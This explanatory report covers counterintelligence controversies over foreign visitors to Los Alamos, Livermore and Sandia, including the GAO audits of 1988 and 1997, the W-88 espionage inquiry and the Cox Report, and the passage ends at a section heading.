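# Foreign Visitors at US National Laboratories: The Counterintelligence Controversies and What They Imply for AI Developers

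## Why nuclear weapons laboratories admit foreign visitors, and how access is controlled

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. All three also receive foreign scientists and officials, with about 7,000 visits in 1996. Since the 1980s, auditors and members of Congress have accused DOE of admitting these visitors without adequate checks. DOE has mostly answered that the visits help its own research and that it can manage the risk. The dispute is about counterintelligence, which means detecting and defeating foreign spying and is separate from guarding buildings and documents. It matters to any organization that keeps valuable technical secrets and admits foreign visitors, which now includes the companies that train the most capable AI models.

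### Secret work and open science on one site

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, began in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, followed in 1949, and Livermore, in California, in 1952. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon, such as the electrical arming and firing systems. Contractors run all three laboratories, so the person who meets a foreign visitor at the gate usually works for a contractor, not the government.

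Most of DOE's other laboratories have no weapons mission. In *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025), DOE's intelligence chief told a House subcommittee that the three weapons laboratories often do classified work and need the tightest security, while the laboratories under DOE's Office of Science do fundamental research and host thousands of scientists from around the world.

The weapons laboratories also do open science, partly because their secret work draws on subjects that are not secret. Most of the world's experts in lasers, computing and materials publish their findings, and a laboratory that stopped talking to them would have to rediscover much of what they know. The three laboratories also work on subjects well beyond weapons. *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office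 (GAO), lists biomedicine, environmental clean-up, climate, and basic research that each laboratory chooses for itself, such as astrophysics. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant fusion laser, supports both national security work and basic research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

US rules on federally funded research also generally encourage sharing with foreign collaborators, with limits for classified research and some export-controlled technical information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). The long argument has been over unclassified access. Classified visits go through a separate channel under international agreements, and in 1997 they were mainly for British and other NATO nationals.

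### What the laboratories get from visitors

The most obvious benefit of admitting foreign visitors is research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which keeps weapons information secret, also provides for international cooperation on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and DOE wants to benefit from other countries' advances without paying for all of them. According to GAO, 30 French nationals came to Livermore in 1995 for stays of one to two years to work on inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful beams crush a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. Such work requires people to be on site for a long time, working directly on the experiment.

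Admitting foreign scientists is closely tied to recruitment, since those on long stays may be guests, consultants or employees. Tilden, the official responsible for counterintelligence, argued for admitting them. He told the subcommittee that the weapons laboratories, like the science laboratories, rely on a global pool of talent, and that attracting the most skilled scientists is crucial to winning the race in AI and other emerging technologies.

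Laboratories also admit foreign visitors to promote nuclear safety and nonproliferation. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States wanted Russia to secure and account for its bomb material. Five Russians spent three days at Los Alamos in 1994 on the control, accounting and physical protection of nuclear materials, and 13 more came in 1995 for a one-day workshop on storing and disposing of plutonium. Visitors from friendlier countries could not have taken their place, because the plutonium was in Russia. The visits that do most for nonproliferation therefore tend to involve the nationals whom DOE has most cause to watch. Congress suspended visits from sensitive countries in 1999 but accepted this risk for some programmes. The old text of the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries* exempted those for threat reduction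 in the former Soviet states and for protecting nuclear materials.

Arms control also brings foreign visitors. The United States lets the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks on nuclear materials, inspect some of its sites. The statute now in force, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, still lets DOE admit those inspectors and participants in nonproliferation exchanges under binding international agreements.

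### One visitor's path through the controls

Suppose a materials scientist wants to spend three months at Los Alamos on unclassified work. She comes from a country that DOE treats as sensitive, but not from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A 2024 law bars citizens of those four countries from the non-public parts of weapons sites unless DOE grants a waiver. Her stay counts as an assignment because it will last at least 30 days; a shorter stay would be a visit. Jefferson Lab's *Unclassified Foreign Visits & Assignment*, a page for users of a DOE physics laboratory in Virginia, uses the 30-day threshold, although DOE's threshold in the 1980s was one week. Visitors mostly talk, tour and watch, while assignees join in the work. In the mid-1990s, assignees made up over a quarter of the foreigners at the weapons laboratories.

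A foreign visitor needs a host, a laboratory employee who is answerable for what the visitor does on site. At Berkeley Lab, one of the science laboratories, the host files a request and the visitor supplies a CV and visa, according to *Site Access for Foreign National Visitors*. The Department of Energy's current rules, in *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), require the request to state what information or technology the visitor will use, which part of the site they will enter and why they need to, which DOE programme benefits, and the dates of the visit. The CV must cover every job since the visitor was 18. All of this goes into a central database that only US citizens may open. Using the laboratory's data or software from abroad also requires a request.

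DOE next checks whether the visitor counts as a national of a country on its sensitive countries list. Nationals of these countries get extra review before entry, for reasons such as national security, nuclear proliferation or support for terrorism, but the listing alone does not keep anyone out. Someone born in a listed country, or employed by an institution there, counts as a sensitive-country national whatever their citizenship, and DOE applies the strictest category to anyone with ties to several countries. The 25 entries on the 1997 list included countries that were not US adversaries, such as Israel, India, Taiwan and Ukraine.

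How much more checking she needs depends on where she is going and why. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2010), an earlier version of the rules, set out the requirements in a table by country, subject, place and length of stay. A visitor from a sensitive country needed no background check if she would discuss no sensitive topics and the site did no classified work. The same visitor needed a completed check before entering a controlled building at Los Alamos. The rules still broadly follow this pattern, and our scientist must wait for her indices check, a search of FBI and CIA records for existing information about her. DOE advises laboratories to allow 45 days.

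Someone must also review the subject of the visitor's work. A sensitive subject is an unclassified topic that DOE restricts, for example because it falls under export controls. Sensitivity is hard to judge. DOE listed inertial confinement fusion because of its link to weapons testing, even though scientists around the world work on it and publish their results. DOE's export-control officials told GAO that sensitivity often depends on the country the visitor will return to, how advanced that country's technology is, and what it wants to use the information for. A host who understands the physics may know none of this, which is a reason to have a second person review the topic.

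The decision then goes to an approving official, who must be a US citizen. DOE's local office can delegate this power to the laboratory director, who can delegate it once more. The counterintelligence officers advise but cannot veto. If the approving official disagrees with their view of the risk, the head of DOE's local office decides, so a research manager who wants the visitor can be overruled.

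Once a visitor arrives, the host is responsible for overseeing the visit. The Department of Energy requires hosts to understand the visitor's work well enough to follow what she is doing, to report anything suspicious, and to take on no more foreign visitors than one person can manage. Counterintelligence officers may brief the host beforehand on topics to avoid and ask afterwards how the visit went. An escort has the narrower job of staying with the visitor where the site's security plan requires it. The host does not necessarily have to escort the visitor. At Los Alamos and Sandia in the 1990s, a host could satisfy the rules after hours by knowing where the visitor was, without being in the room.

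A foreign visitor's access depends on the area of the laboratory. Open areas, such as cafeterias and museums, admit the public. Controlled areas, which DOE calls property protection areas, hold valuable equipment and sensitive but unclassified papers, and are secured by badges and card readers. Security areas hold the classified work and are guarded, and foreign visitors there need a specific plan and a constant escort. GAO found that only 5 to 10 percent of foreign visitors entered a security area, usually briefly. Most went to the controlled areas. The strongest protections therefore cover places few visitors go, while security in the controlled areas depends heavily on the host.

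### What an indices check can and cannot find

The check is less thorough than its name suggests. DOE sends the visitor's details to the agencies, which search their files for a criminal record, evidence of espionage, or ties to an intelligence service or terrorist group. (The current statute names the Director of National Intelligence, where the old one named the head of the CIA.) The agencies don't conduct a new investigation of the visitor, so the check can find only people who have already come to someone's attention.

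About 4 percent of the background checks DOE obtained on visitors from sensitive countries to the weapons laboratories between 1994 and 1996 turned up derogatory information. DOE rarely refused these visits. Officials instead tightened the escort, shortened the stay, or ruled out certain buildings and topics. The checks therefore work mainly as warnings, which are useful only if they come before the visitor arrives.

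A background check cannot identify a visitor as a risk if the agencies have no record of that person. DOE officials said so in GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988), and explained that they therefore treated every foreign visitor as a possible risk and relied chiefly on security plans and reports from hosts. In 1997 DOE argued that GAO overrated the checks, because foreign intelligence services were making more use of "non-official collectors", people who are not intelligence officers and on whom a check would find nothing. GAO replied that the check was one factor among several, but still useful.

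Both had a point, but DOE's is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to judge visitors by their files. A file check gives the same clean result for a scientist with a real research project whom an intelligence service questions after the trip as for one whom nobody questions. The 4 percent counts only hits, so it doesn't show how many collectors the files missed.

### Three ways a visit can serve espionage

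The claim that foreign visitors are a spying risk covers several different worries, and evidence for one may not support another.

The obvious risk is that a visitor learns something directly, perhaps by reading a document left on a desk or noticing which machines a building contains. Small observations can add up. DOE studies in 1984 and 1985 concluded that outsiders could work out information about classified programmes from unclassified data or by watching activity at the sites. A visitor might also use elicitation, which means drawing out protected information through ordinary-seeming conversation. For example, she might describe a method that failed and wait for a colleague to explain why. Scientists like explaining things, and a colleague who does secret work in one building still knows about it when he talks to visitors in another. Locked doors protect documents, but the laboratory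 relies on subject review, the briefing and the colleague's good sense to protect information in conversation.

A visitor who takes no technical information can still learn who works on what, and which employees are short of money, feel passed over, or would enjoy an invitation to lecture abroad. Counterintelligence officials told GAO that even short access can help a foreign service pick its targets, and that repeated contact over a long period builds relationships it can use later. Long assignments suit this better than tours do. Any damage may occur years later and in another country, so a visitor's good conduct on site is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An escort doesn't prevent this, because getting to know colleagues is part of the visit's purpose. Debriefing the staff might help if they report approaches such as invitations to lecture abroad.

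Visits can also help a spy who already works at the laboratory. An insider, meaning someone with authorised and continuing access such as an employee or contractor, can obtain secrets without a visitor's help but needs a way to pass them on and receive instructions without arousing suspicion. A scientific visit gives the insider an official reason to meet a foreigner. The risk is greater if the insider is also the host, because the host describes the purpose of the visit in the request and is expected to report anything odd about it.

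But a visit is only one of many pretexts for meeting laboratory staff and cultivating them. GAO described a man whom DOE had refused to admit to a weapons laboratory. He instead met laboratory officials off-site, entered a non-DOE federal facility, and watched his program run on a supercomputer with his host's help.

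## 1988 to 1998: audits find visitors admitted without background checks

In July 1987 Senator John Glenn asked GAO how many foreigners took part in work at the weapons laboratories and whether DOE could tell which of them posed a risk. GAO reported its findings in October 1988. Nine years later it audited the same three laboratories and found most of the same faults, although DOE had rewritten its rules twice in between.

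### The 1988 audit

Between January 1986 and September 1987, the laboratories admitted about 6,700 foreign visitors. Of these, 222 came from communist countries and 675 from other countries that DOE considered sensitive, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. GAO examined the files of 818 of these 897 people, covering all of those at Livermore and Sandia and a random 78 percent of those at Los Alamos. The sample was so nearly complete that sampling error could not plausibly explain the results.

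DOE's rules required an indices check on 176 of the 181 visitors from communist countries in the sample. DOE completed 6 of these checks before the visitors arrived. It received results for another 51 during or after the visit and obtained no data on the remaining 119. The rules were looser for the 637 visitors from other sensitive countries. Only 77 of them needed a check, and DOE had 14 of the results in time.

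Some checks were missing because the FBI and CIA were slow, sometimes taking more than six months to answer a request that DOE had made two or three months before a visit. But DOE's Albuquerque office, which oversaw Los Alamos and Sandia, never requested 138 of the 143 checks missing at those laboratories. The San Francisco office, which oversaw Livermore, did request checks, and in August 1986 it ruled that visitors from communist countries could not enter until the results arrived. It had results for only two of the next 30 such visitors. It waived the rule for 15 and let in the other 13 without a waiver.

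DOE also failed to use information it already had. Its staff had drawn up a classified watch list of foreign organizations suspected of nuclear weapons work, so that the Commerce Department could refer risky exports to DOE for review. About 10 percent of the 637 visitors came from organizations on the list, but the field offices handling their visits did not know about it, and these visitors could enter a weapons laboratory without the DOE review that sensitive exports to their institutes faced.

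DOE said it relied mainly on security plans and hosts' reports, but it often did not receive them. It received 89 of the 248 security plans it should have had. Sandia had written nearly all of its plans but sent DOE only 6. Hosts were required to file 187 reports on what happened during visits, but they filed 44 by the 30-day deadline and never filed 55.

The laboratories' review of the subjects of visits was even weaker. They had identified one of the 818 visits as involving a sensitive subject, but GAO found at least 37 others, including those of 11 Chinese visitors who came to Livermore to discuss inertial confinement fusion. Another 14 visitors came to discuss subjects that were useful for weapons but missing from DOE's list of sensitive subjects. Two of them, also from China, came to discuss making parts for special cameras used in nuclear tests.

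The visitors DOE admitted without a completed check included three suspected foreign agents. One of them visited two laboratories within a week and entered a secure area under escort, although the field office manager had told headquarters he planned to keep the visitor in public areas. The warning from the indices check arrived two months later.

DOE officials did not think the missing checks had caused significant security problems. Several officials in DOE's weapons office disagreed, telling GAO that DOE had found few problems because it checked so little, and that this had given it a false sense of security. Fultz (1988) told Glenn's committee in *DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Has Major Weaknesses* that GAO had "little confidence" that the laboratories were adequately protecting weapons-related information.

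DOE accepted that it had a problem. It revised its visitor order in 1989 and again in 1992, set up a counterintelligence office at headquarters, and built a shared computer network for visitor records, according to a later GAO statement, *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist* (Fultz, 1998).

### More visitors and fewer checks

Foreign visits rose quickly after the Cold War ended. In *Information on Foreign Visitors to the Weapons Laboratories*, Steinhardt (1996) told Congress that GAO had counted an average of almost 5,900 a year at the three laboratories between January 1993 and June 1996, up 55 percent from about 3,800 a year in 1986 and 1987. Visits from sensitive countries rose by more than 225 percent, from 513 a year to 1,679.

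Nearly two-thirds of the increase in sensitive-country visits came from the former Soviet Union, whose visitors rose from 33 a year in the 1980s to 785. Chinese visits rose from 67 a year to 410. Some of this growth was deliberate policy, because of joint work to secure Russian nuclear material. Changes to the sensitive list do not explain the growth, because DOE removed 13 countries from it in July 1994. If anything, the later figures understate the increase.

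DOE meanwhile handed much of the approval work to the laboratories. In 1988 a DOE office had to approve every visitor from a sensitive country. By 1996 the laboratories could approve all visitors themselves except senior foreign officials and people who would enter secure areas or discuss sensitive subjects. Los Alamos itself approved 94 percent of its foreign visitors in 1995.

The revised order made the rules on background checks stricter at first by requiring DOE to complete a check on every assignee from a sensitive country before the assignment began. But DOE granted Los Alamos and Sandia a partial exception. From August 1994, when they put it into effect, the two laboratories had to request checks only on foreigners who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Laboratory officials said the earlier system had created backlogs and forced them to cancel visits.

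They had a real grievance, but the exception was seriously flawed because most visitors would now be checked only if someone at the laboratory recognized the subject as sensitive. The 1988 audit had found that the laboratories identified only one of at least 38 visits involving sensitive subjects.

### The 1997 audit

In May 1996 the House Committee on National Security directed GAO to review foreign visits to the laboratories again. For visits from 1994 to 1996, GAO compared the laboratories' visitor and badge records with DOE's counterintelligence database. It also obtained some background checks directly from the FBI, read the laboratories' records of security incidents, and toured buildings. It did not independently verify the databases it used.

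The laboratories had admitted 5,472 visits from sensitive countries in those years, and DOE had obtained 892 background checks. The rates varied greatly from one laboratory to another:

| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries | Checks obtained | Share checked | Chinese visits checked | Russian visits checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | 39% | 46% |
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | 2% | 10% |
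| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| All three | 5,472 | 892 | 16% | 14% | 20% |

The requirement to obtain the checks came from DOE's own order, not from the law, as Government Executive (1997) stated in its report on the audit. The order left checks on short-term visitors to the discretion of the counterintelligence staff, and DOE had excused two of the laboratories from most of the requirement. By the 1990s audit, DOE had therefore largely removed the requirement that officials ignored in 1988, so the 5 percent figure does not show how often Los Alamos and Sandia broke the rules.

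Livermore's record makes the exception harder to defend. Livermore had about as many foreign visitors as Los Alamos in 1996 and never asked to be excused, yet DOE obtained checks on its visitors at nearly nine times the Los Alamos rate. In Los Alamos's defense, it received many more people from sensitive countries and had far fewer staff to deal with them.

GAO documented 13 cases in which people with suspected links to foreign intelligence entered without a background check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. Sandia had approved another eight such people, but its records were too poor to show whether they ever came. The true number was probably higher, because the CIA refused to let GAO see its data. Of the checks that DOE did obtain, 4 percent returned derogatory information. At that rate, new checks for the 4,580 visits that went without one would have produced about 180 warnings.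 This estimate is rough, because the visitors DOE checked may have been riskier than the rest, and DOE already had current results on some of the others.

### Sensitive subjects, loose papers and late nights

The laboratories were somewhat better than before at recognizing sensitive subjects. They identified 72 such visits between January 1994 and July 1996. GAO then picked 167 other visits and compared their stated purposes with DOE's list. It found numerous cases that the laboratories should have sent for review:

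- Sixteen visits and assignments to Livermore involved inertial confinement fusion, which the list named.
- A Russian visit to Los Alamos dealt with detecting secret nuclear tests.
- An Indian scientist from a defence-related facility worked at Los Alamos on the structure of beryllium compounds (beryllium metal is used in nuclear weapons).
- A British scientist at Livermore worked on three-dimensional simulations of implosions.

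GAO chose the 167 cases by judgement, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate. DOE's export-control officials also said they couldn't fully establish from the paperwork whether each visit had involved a sensitive subject. But the cases do show that hosts made that decision about their own visits, without the experts getting a chance to weigh in. The staff who processed the requests at Los Alamos and Sandia lacked the technical background to question the hosts. Livermore began sending every sensitive-country request to a weapons expert in August 1996, and Sandia gave the job to an export-control official that December.

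Security inside the buildings was often careless. At one laboratory, someone left six boxes of papers, marked "sensitive material" in red, in an open hallway that foreign visitors used. In a security test at another site, a team without badges carried a complete computer system out of a controlled area while talking openly about taking more. An employee watched and did not challenge them. One host received visitors from sensitive countries ten times without following the approval rules.

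The laboratories also had different rules for after-hours access. Los Alamos and Sandia let people from sensitive countries into controlled areas after hours without an escort, but Livermore did not. Sandia began to require its counterintelligence office's approval for this in November 1996, while Los Alamos kept its policy to preserve what one official called a "campus atmosphere". Stricter rules caused their own problem when one host moved his sensitive-country assignees and his research to a building outside the laboratory after learning that he had to limit their late-night access.

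DOE's regular security surveys found little of this. The most recent ones had rated the visitor programme at all three laboratories satisfactory, but they mainly covered how the laboratories organized and managed the programme, not whether sensitive information was safe.

### A counterintelligence programme without authority

In 1996 Los Alamos spent $100,000 on counterintelligence and had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff for it. Nearly 1,000 people from sensitive countries visited that year. Livermore had 5.5 staff for about 550 such visitors. DOE headquarters could identify only one review it had ever done of a weapons laboratory's counterintelligence programme. After that review, at Los Alamos in 1996, headquarters concluded that the programme only minimally met DOE's requirements.

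DOE also lacked an overall assessment of which countries wanted which technologies from which laboratories. Its counterintelligence staff had produced about 25 studies of particular threats, such as Russian organized crime, but both DOE and FBI officials told GAO that they needed an overall assessment. Without one, DOE had little basis for deciding which visits to prioritize for its limited number of checks and briefings.

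An underlying problem was that each laboratory paid for counterintelligence out of its own overheads, and DOE could not compel it to accept recommendations. The FBI found that this left counterintelligence officers with divided loyalties, because they worked for managers whose main interest was research. When Congress gave DOE an extra $5 million for counterintelligence in fiscal 1997, some facilities responded by reducing or ending their own spending. An FBI official posted to DOE in 1988 to advise on counterintelligence had already found the senior managers inaccessible, according to a chronology on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

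President Clinton tried to fix the chain of command in February 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 61. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024), an inquiry into the suspected theft of a warhead design had made him concerned that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories. He acted on recommendations a government counterintelligence board had made in September 1997, the month of GAO's audit, so the audit is unlikely to have been the main cause of the directive.

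Under the unclassified terms in FAS's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, a senior FBI executive would run a new counterintelligence office that reported to the Secretary of Energy. Laboratory directors would answer to the Secretary for counterintelligence at their sites, and DOE would write goals and performance measures into their contracts. The new office would inspect the programme every year. Clinton did not try to reduce the number of visitors, but told DOE to open an Office of Foreign Visits and Assignments "to facilitate the participation of qualified foreign nationals" while guarding against foreign threats.

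### The laboratories' answer

DOE had agreed with all of GAO's recommendations in 1997. The laboratory directors responded to a House subcommittee on October 6, 1998. Tarter (1998), Livermore's director, disputed the 44 percent figure in *The Department of Energy's Foreign Visitor Program*. He argued that it counted only visits for which Livermore could produce a record of the check. He was certain that the real share was much higher but gave no figure of his own. GAO had partly acknowledged this, noting that some Livermore requests had produced no new check because DOE still held a current result. Tarter added that Livermore now checked every Chinese and Russian visitor and kept sensitive-country nationals off national security projects unless it granted a waiver.

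The director of Los Alamos, Browne (1998), said that the laboratory had received almost 3,000 foreign visitors and assignees in the previous fiscal year, about a third of them from sensitive countries. He argued that the laboratory could not do its work without foreign visitors and assignees, and that some of its job advertisements drew no American applicants. Only 88 of the sensitive-country visitors had entered secure areas, and 86 of those were Russians. Many of the laboratory's Russian visitors were working on joint projects to control and dispose of plutonium. The United States therefore had its own reasons to admit most of the visitors who entered secure areas, and DOE headquarters had to approve each of them.

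Browne also said that since June 1998 Los Alamos had barred sensitive-country visitors from divisions whose main work was nuclear weapons, unless they came under agreements between governments, and had made no other exceptions. Its staff had received 382 counterintelligence briefings and debriefings that year, four times as many as four years earlier.

Fultz told the subcommittee that DOE had agreed with the 1988 recommendations but "never fully implemented them". He also opposed DOE's new plan to let laboratory directors approve visits from sensitive countries or on sensitive subjects, which DOE wanted because headquarters approval was slow. GAO repeated the warning eight days later in *DOE Needs To Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors To Its Weapons Laboratories* (1998).

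The experience of Los Alamos and Sandia after 1994 supports GAO's position, but the 1988 audit gives reason to doubt that the level of approval mattered most. In the 1980s, DOE's own Albuquerque office was responsible for requesting the checks and did not request them. Approval by someone outside the laboratory helps only if that person has the time, technical knowledge and background information to refuse.

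### Whether visitors took any secrets

The audits measured whether officials followed rules, not whether secrets were safe. A laboratory could lose information even if it checked every visitor, and skipping the checks did not necessarily mean that any was lost.

Neither audit documented a case in which a visitor stole a secret. In 1988 GAO could not determine whether the laboratories had lost sensitive or classified information, and in 1997 it could not confirm that any of the 13 visitors with suspected intelligence links had compromised security. GAO had difficulty finding out because the CIA refused both times to share what it knew about visitors, and the FBI would not discuss possible espionage at the laboratories. Sandia looked for losses in its controlled areas and reported in March 1997 that it had found no sign of visitors compromising sensitive information. The other two laboratories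 had not yet made a comparable assessment.

GAO found that classified information had reached foreigners by accident. One department sent a newsletter containing classified information to 24 people without clearances, 11 of whom were foreign visitors, some of them from a sensitive country. Laboratory employees had also accidentally disclosed classified information to foreign visitors at unclassified workshops and conferences. These incidents are the closest either audit came to proving a loss, although GAO did not say what the information was or whether any foreign government obtained it. Background checks would not have prevented these disclosures, because employees made the mistakes and the foreigners involved may have had clean records.

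Counterintelligence officials also briefed GAO on secret evidence of recent cases of possible theft or compromise in which foreign nationals at the laboratories "played a prominent role". In 1998 Fultz went further and said that investigations had shown that security had been jeopardized, but the details were classified. Outsiders cannot tell how serious these cases were. They also cannot tell whether the people involved were visitors in the ordinary sense, because DOE counted the laboratories' foreign employees as visitors too.

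The best-known espionage suspicion of the period did not appear to involve the visitor programme. In a closed session on the day of the October 1998 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Duncan Hunter, asked about espionage losses at the laboratories, and DOE's witnesses did not mention the warhead inquiry. He called them back in April 1999 to explain, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Recent Counterintelligence Problems at Department of Energy Laboratories* (1999). Elizabeth Moler, DOE's former deputy secretary, apologized for the omission. She also said that neither the reported espionage at Los Alamos nor an earlier case had involved the visitor programme. Hunter had little patience with the rest of her testimony, but he too said that the Los Alamos case had not involved the programme.

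## 1995 to 1999: the warhead espionage inquiry and the Cox Report

The suspected theft that DOE's witnesses left out of their October 1998 testimony concerned the W-88, the most advanced warhead in the US arsenal. Seven months later, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads. Its report, usually called the Cox Report, made foreign visitors to the laboratories a national political issue, although little of the public evidence for the thefts connects them to a visitor.

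### Test data and a pile of documents

China's nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996 raised the first suspicions of espionage. According to Cox's House Select Committee, China was using them to develop small, light warheads. Its warheads of the late 1970s had been multi-megaton weapons, comparable to American designs of the 1950s, and only large missiles and aircraft could carry them. Smaller warheads would fit on missiles that China could move by road or submarine, which would be much harder to destroy in a first strike. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests by 1996, against about 1,030 by the United States, and some American officials suspected that espionage had helped it develop the smaller warheads with so few.

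The tests could not prove theft. Anyone who wants a small warhead has to solve the same physical problems, so a Chinese design might resemble an American one even if nothing was stolen.

In 1995, a man walked into a US government office in Asia with what an intelligence official called "pounds and pounds" of Chinese documents about China's missiles and nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them were old, irrelevant or already known to analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says*. But one, a 1988 report that China had classified secret, contained design information on the W-88 and technical details of five other US warheads.

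The CIA decided in 1996 that the man officials called the "walk-in" had been controlled by China's main spy agency. American officials could not explain why China would advertise a successful theft. The Congressional Research Service's *China* lists several theories. China may have wanted to make the agent look credible or its nuclear deterrent look stronger, to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or to throw suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would come home. It may also have blundered, or the man may have been selling papers for his own profit.

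Analysts at the CIA and other agencies still concluded that the document contained US warhead information. That could be true even if the man was lying about himself, because a spy agency can hand over genuine material for its own reasons. His motives matter more for estimating how much China knew, since whoever chose the papers could have made China's knowledge look greater or smaller than it was. Nothing published about the document shows how the information reached China.

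According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, it was public knowledge that the W-88 warhead sits in a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches across at the base, and explodes with a force of about 500 kilotons. The document mattered because some of what it contained was still classified.

### DOE's search for a source

DOE was already investigating the Chinese tests, and the document gave it something specific to trace. Early in the inquiry, officials compared the people who had worked on the W-88 with those who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 they had identified Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had hosted Chinese visitors, as a suspect. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

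This method could only produce suspects with Chinese contacts. Lee's record as a host was one of the reasons DOE picked him out, so it is weak evidence that visitors had anything to do with the loss.

The inquiry also settled early on Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead. A Justice Department review, posted by FAS, quotes a document whose writer reasoned that, since the information was classified, someone associated with Los Alamos must have passed it to China illegally. But Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, that classified design information was spread throughout DOE's weapons complex, the Defense Department and its contractors. A leak from any of these places could have put the same information in a Chinese document.

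Investigators also concentrated on the W-88 and neglected the other five warheads in the same document. As of January 3, 1999, more than three years after the CIA received the document, neither DOE nor the FBI had begun investigating how China learned about those five. An obvious way to narrow the search would have been to ask who had access to information on all six warheads.

The FBI widened its investigation in April 1999. That August, the leaders of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee reviewed the affair. They took no position on whether China had compromised the W-88, but blamed DOE, the FBI and the Justice Department for a poor investigation. By October 2000, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the FBI had shifted its attention to the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China's spies obtained more secrets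 about missiles, including the heat shield, than about nuclear weapons.

### What the committee alleged

The House set up Cox's committee in June 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It turned to the laboratories only after October 15, when Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had just led a study of missile threats, indicated there was a problem there. The committee then heard testimony on nuclear espionage from DOE, the CIA and the FBI on two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the classified report unanimously on December 30, and the public version appeared on May 25, 1999.

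According to the committee, China had stolen classified information on every warhead then deployed on US long-range ballistic missiles (the W-56, W-62, W-76, W-78, W-87 and W-88) and on the W-70, a warhead for a short-range missile. The W-70 could serve as a "neutron bomb", which kills mainly by radiation. The committee alleged that China had taken its design from Livermore in the late 1970s and had stolen more neutron bomb information from a US weapons laboratory in the mid-1990s.

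China had also obtained information on re-entry vehicles, the hardened shells that protect warheads on the way down, and on a type of explosive less likely to go off by accident. It might have acquired blueprints and weapons computer codes as well. The committee reported another theft, from the mid-1990s, that the Clinton administration would not let it describe.

Six of the seven entries on the list appear, in the public record, to depend on a single document from a walk-in whom Chinese intelligence controlled. That document covered the W-88 and five other warheads. Information on the seventh, the W-70, had been lost separately years earlier.

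The committee judged that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources" and given it design information "on a par with our own". Elsewhere, it admitted that it could not easily estimate how much the losses had sped up Chinese work, "because so much is unknown". It expected China to use the stolen information in warheads for its new mobile missiles. It believed the laboratories were almost certainly still penetrated, and did not expect DOE's new counterintelligence programme to be even minimally effective before 2000.

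### Visitors and the "mosaic"

The committee described a "mosaic" approach, in which China relies on many people, rather than a few master spies, to collect small pieces of information for specialists in China to put together. The pieces come from espionage, published papers and conversations with American scientists. On this theory, a visitor can help expose a secret without learning one, and a security officer who reviews each visit separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

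The committee also described how elicitation worked in meetings between laboratories. Chinese scientists would show that they already knew something about American designs, to "prime the pump", and then raise a problem that both sides had faced. The committee wrote that American scientists had given away useful information this way. Its secret report gave specific examples of classified losses, but the administration did not allow the committee to publish them.

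The Cox Report's main example of worrying visits involved the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs and builds China's nuclear weapons. The academy sent scientists to Los Alamos and Livermore, and its senior managers made at least two trips to the American weapons laboratories in the mid-to-late 1990s. Officially, such visits dealt only with technical arms control and accounting for nuclear materials. The committee worried that the visitors could use the time around the meetings to get to know American weapons scientists and decide whom to approach later.

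Two of the committee's complaints concerned ways around the visitor rules. Scientists from one laboratory had met foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to avoid their own security procedures. Because nothing prevented or detected the transfer of classified files to unclassified computers, foreigners with accounts on those computers, including students, might gain access to secrets without entering a secure building. The committee's claim that DOE's counterintelligence process had no mechanism for identifying or reviewing foreign visitors was less well supported. GAO had found several, though they worked badly.

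The laboratories replied that they learned from the exchanges too, and DOE called some of the insights it gained unique. The committee objected that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims and progress. It also pointed out that, after a decade of critical audits, the government had still not definitively assessed the risks and benefits of admitting foreign visitors.

Cox made a more specific accusation in April 1999, while his committee was waiting to publish. He told the Los Angeles Times that visits by hundreds of Chinese scientists and officials each year gave spy handlers cover to meet their agents inside the laboratories. He called the "foreign deluge" "a very good way for people on the inside to communicate" and insisted that he was not imagining it. Norman Dicks, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed his account, saying, "We didn't interview any of these spies."

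The mechanism is plausible, but Cox's newspaper account gave no example. In its published chapter on the laboratories, the committee instead emphasized visitors finding new targets. An insider who could travel to China also had less need for a visitor. Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos scientist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing secrets to Chinese weapons scientists, which he had done while lecturing in China.

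### The intelligence agencies' assessment

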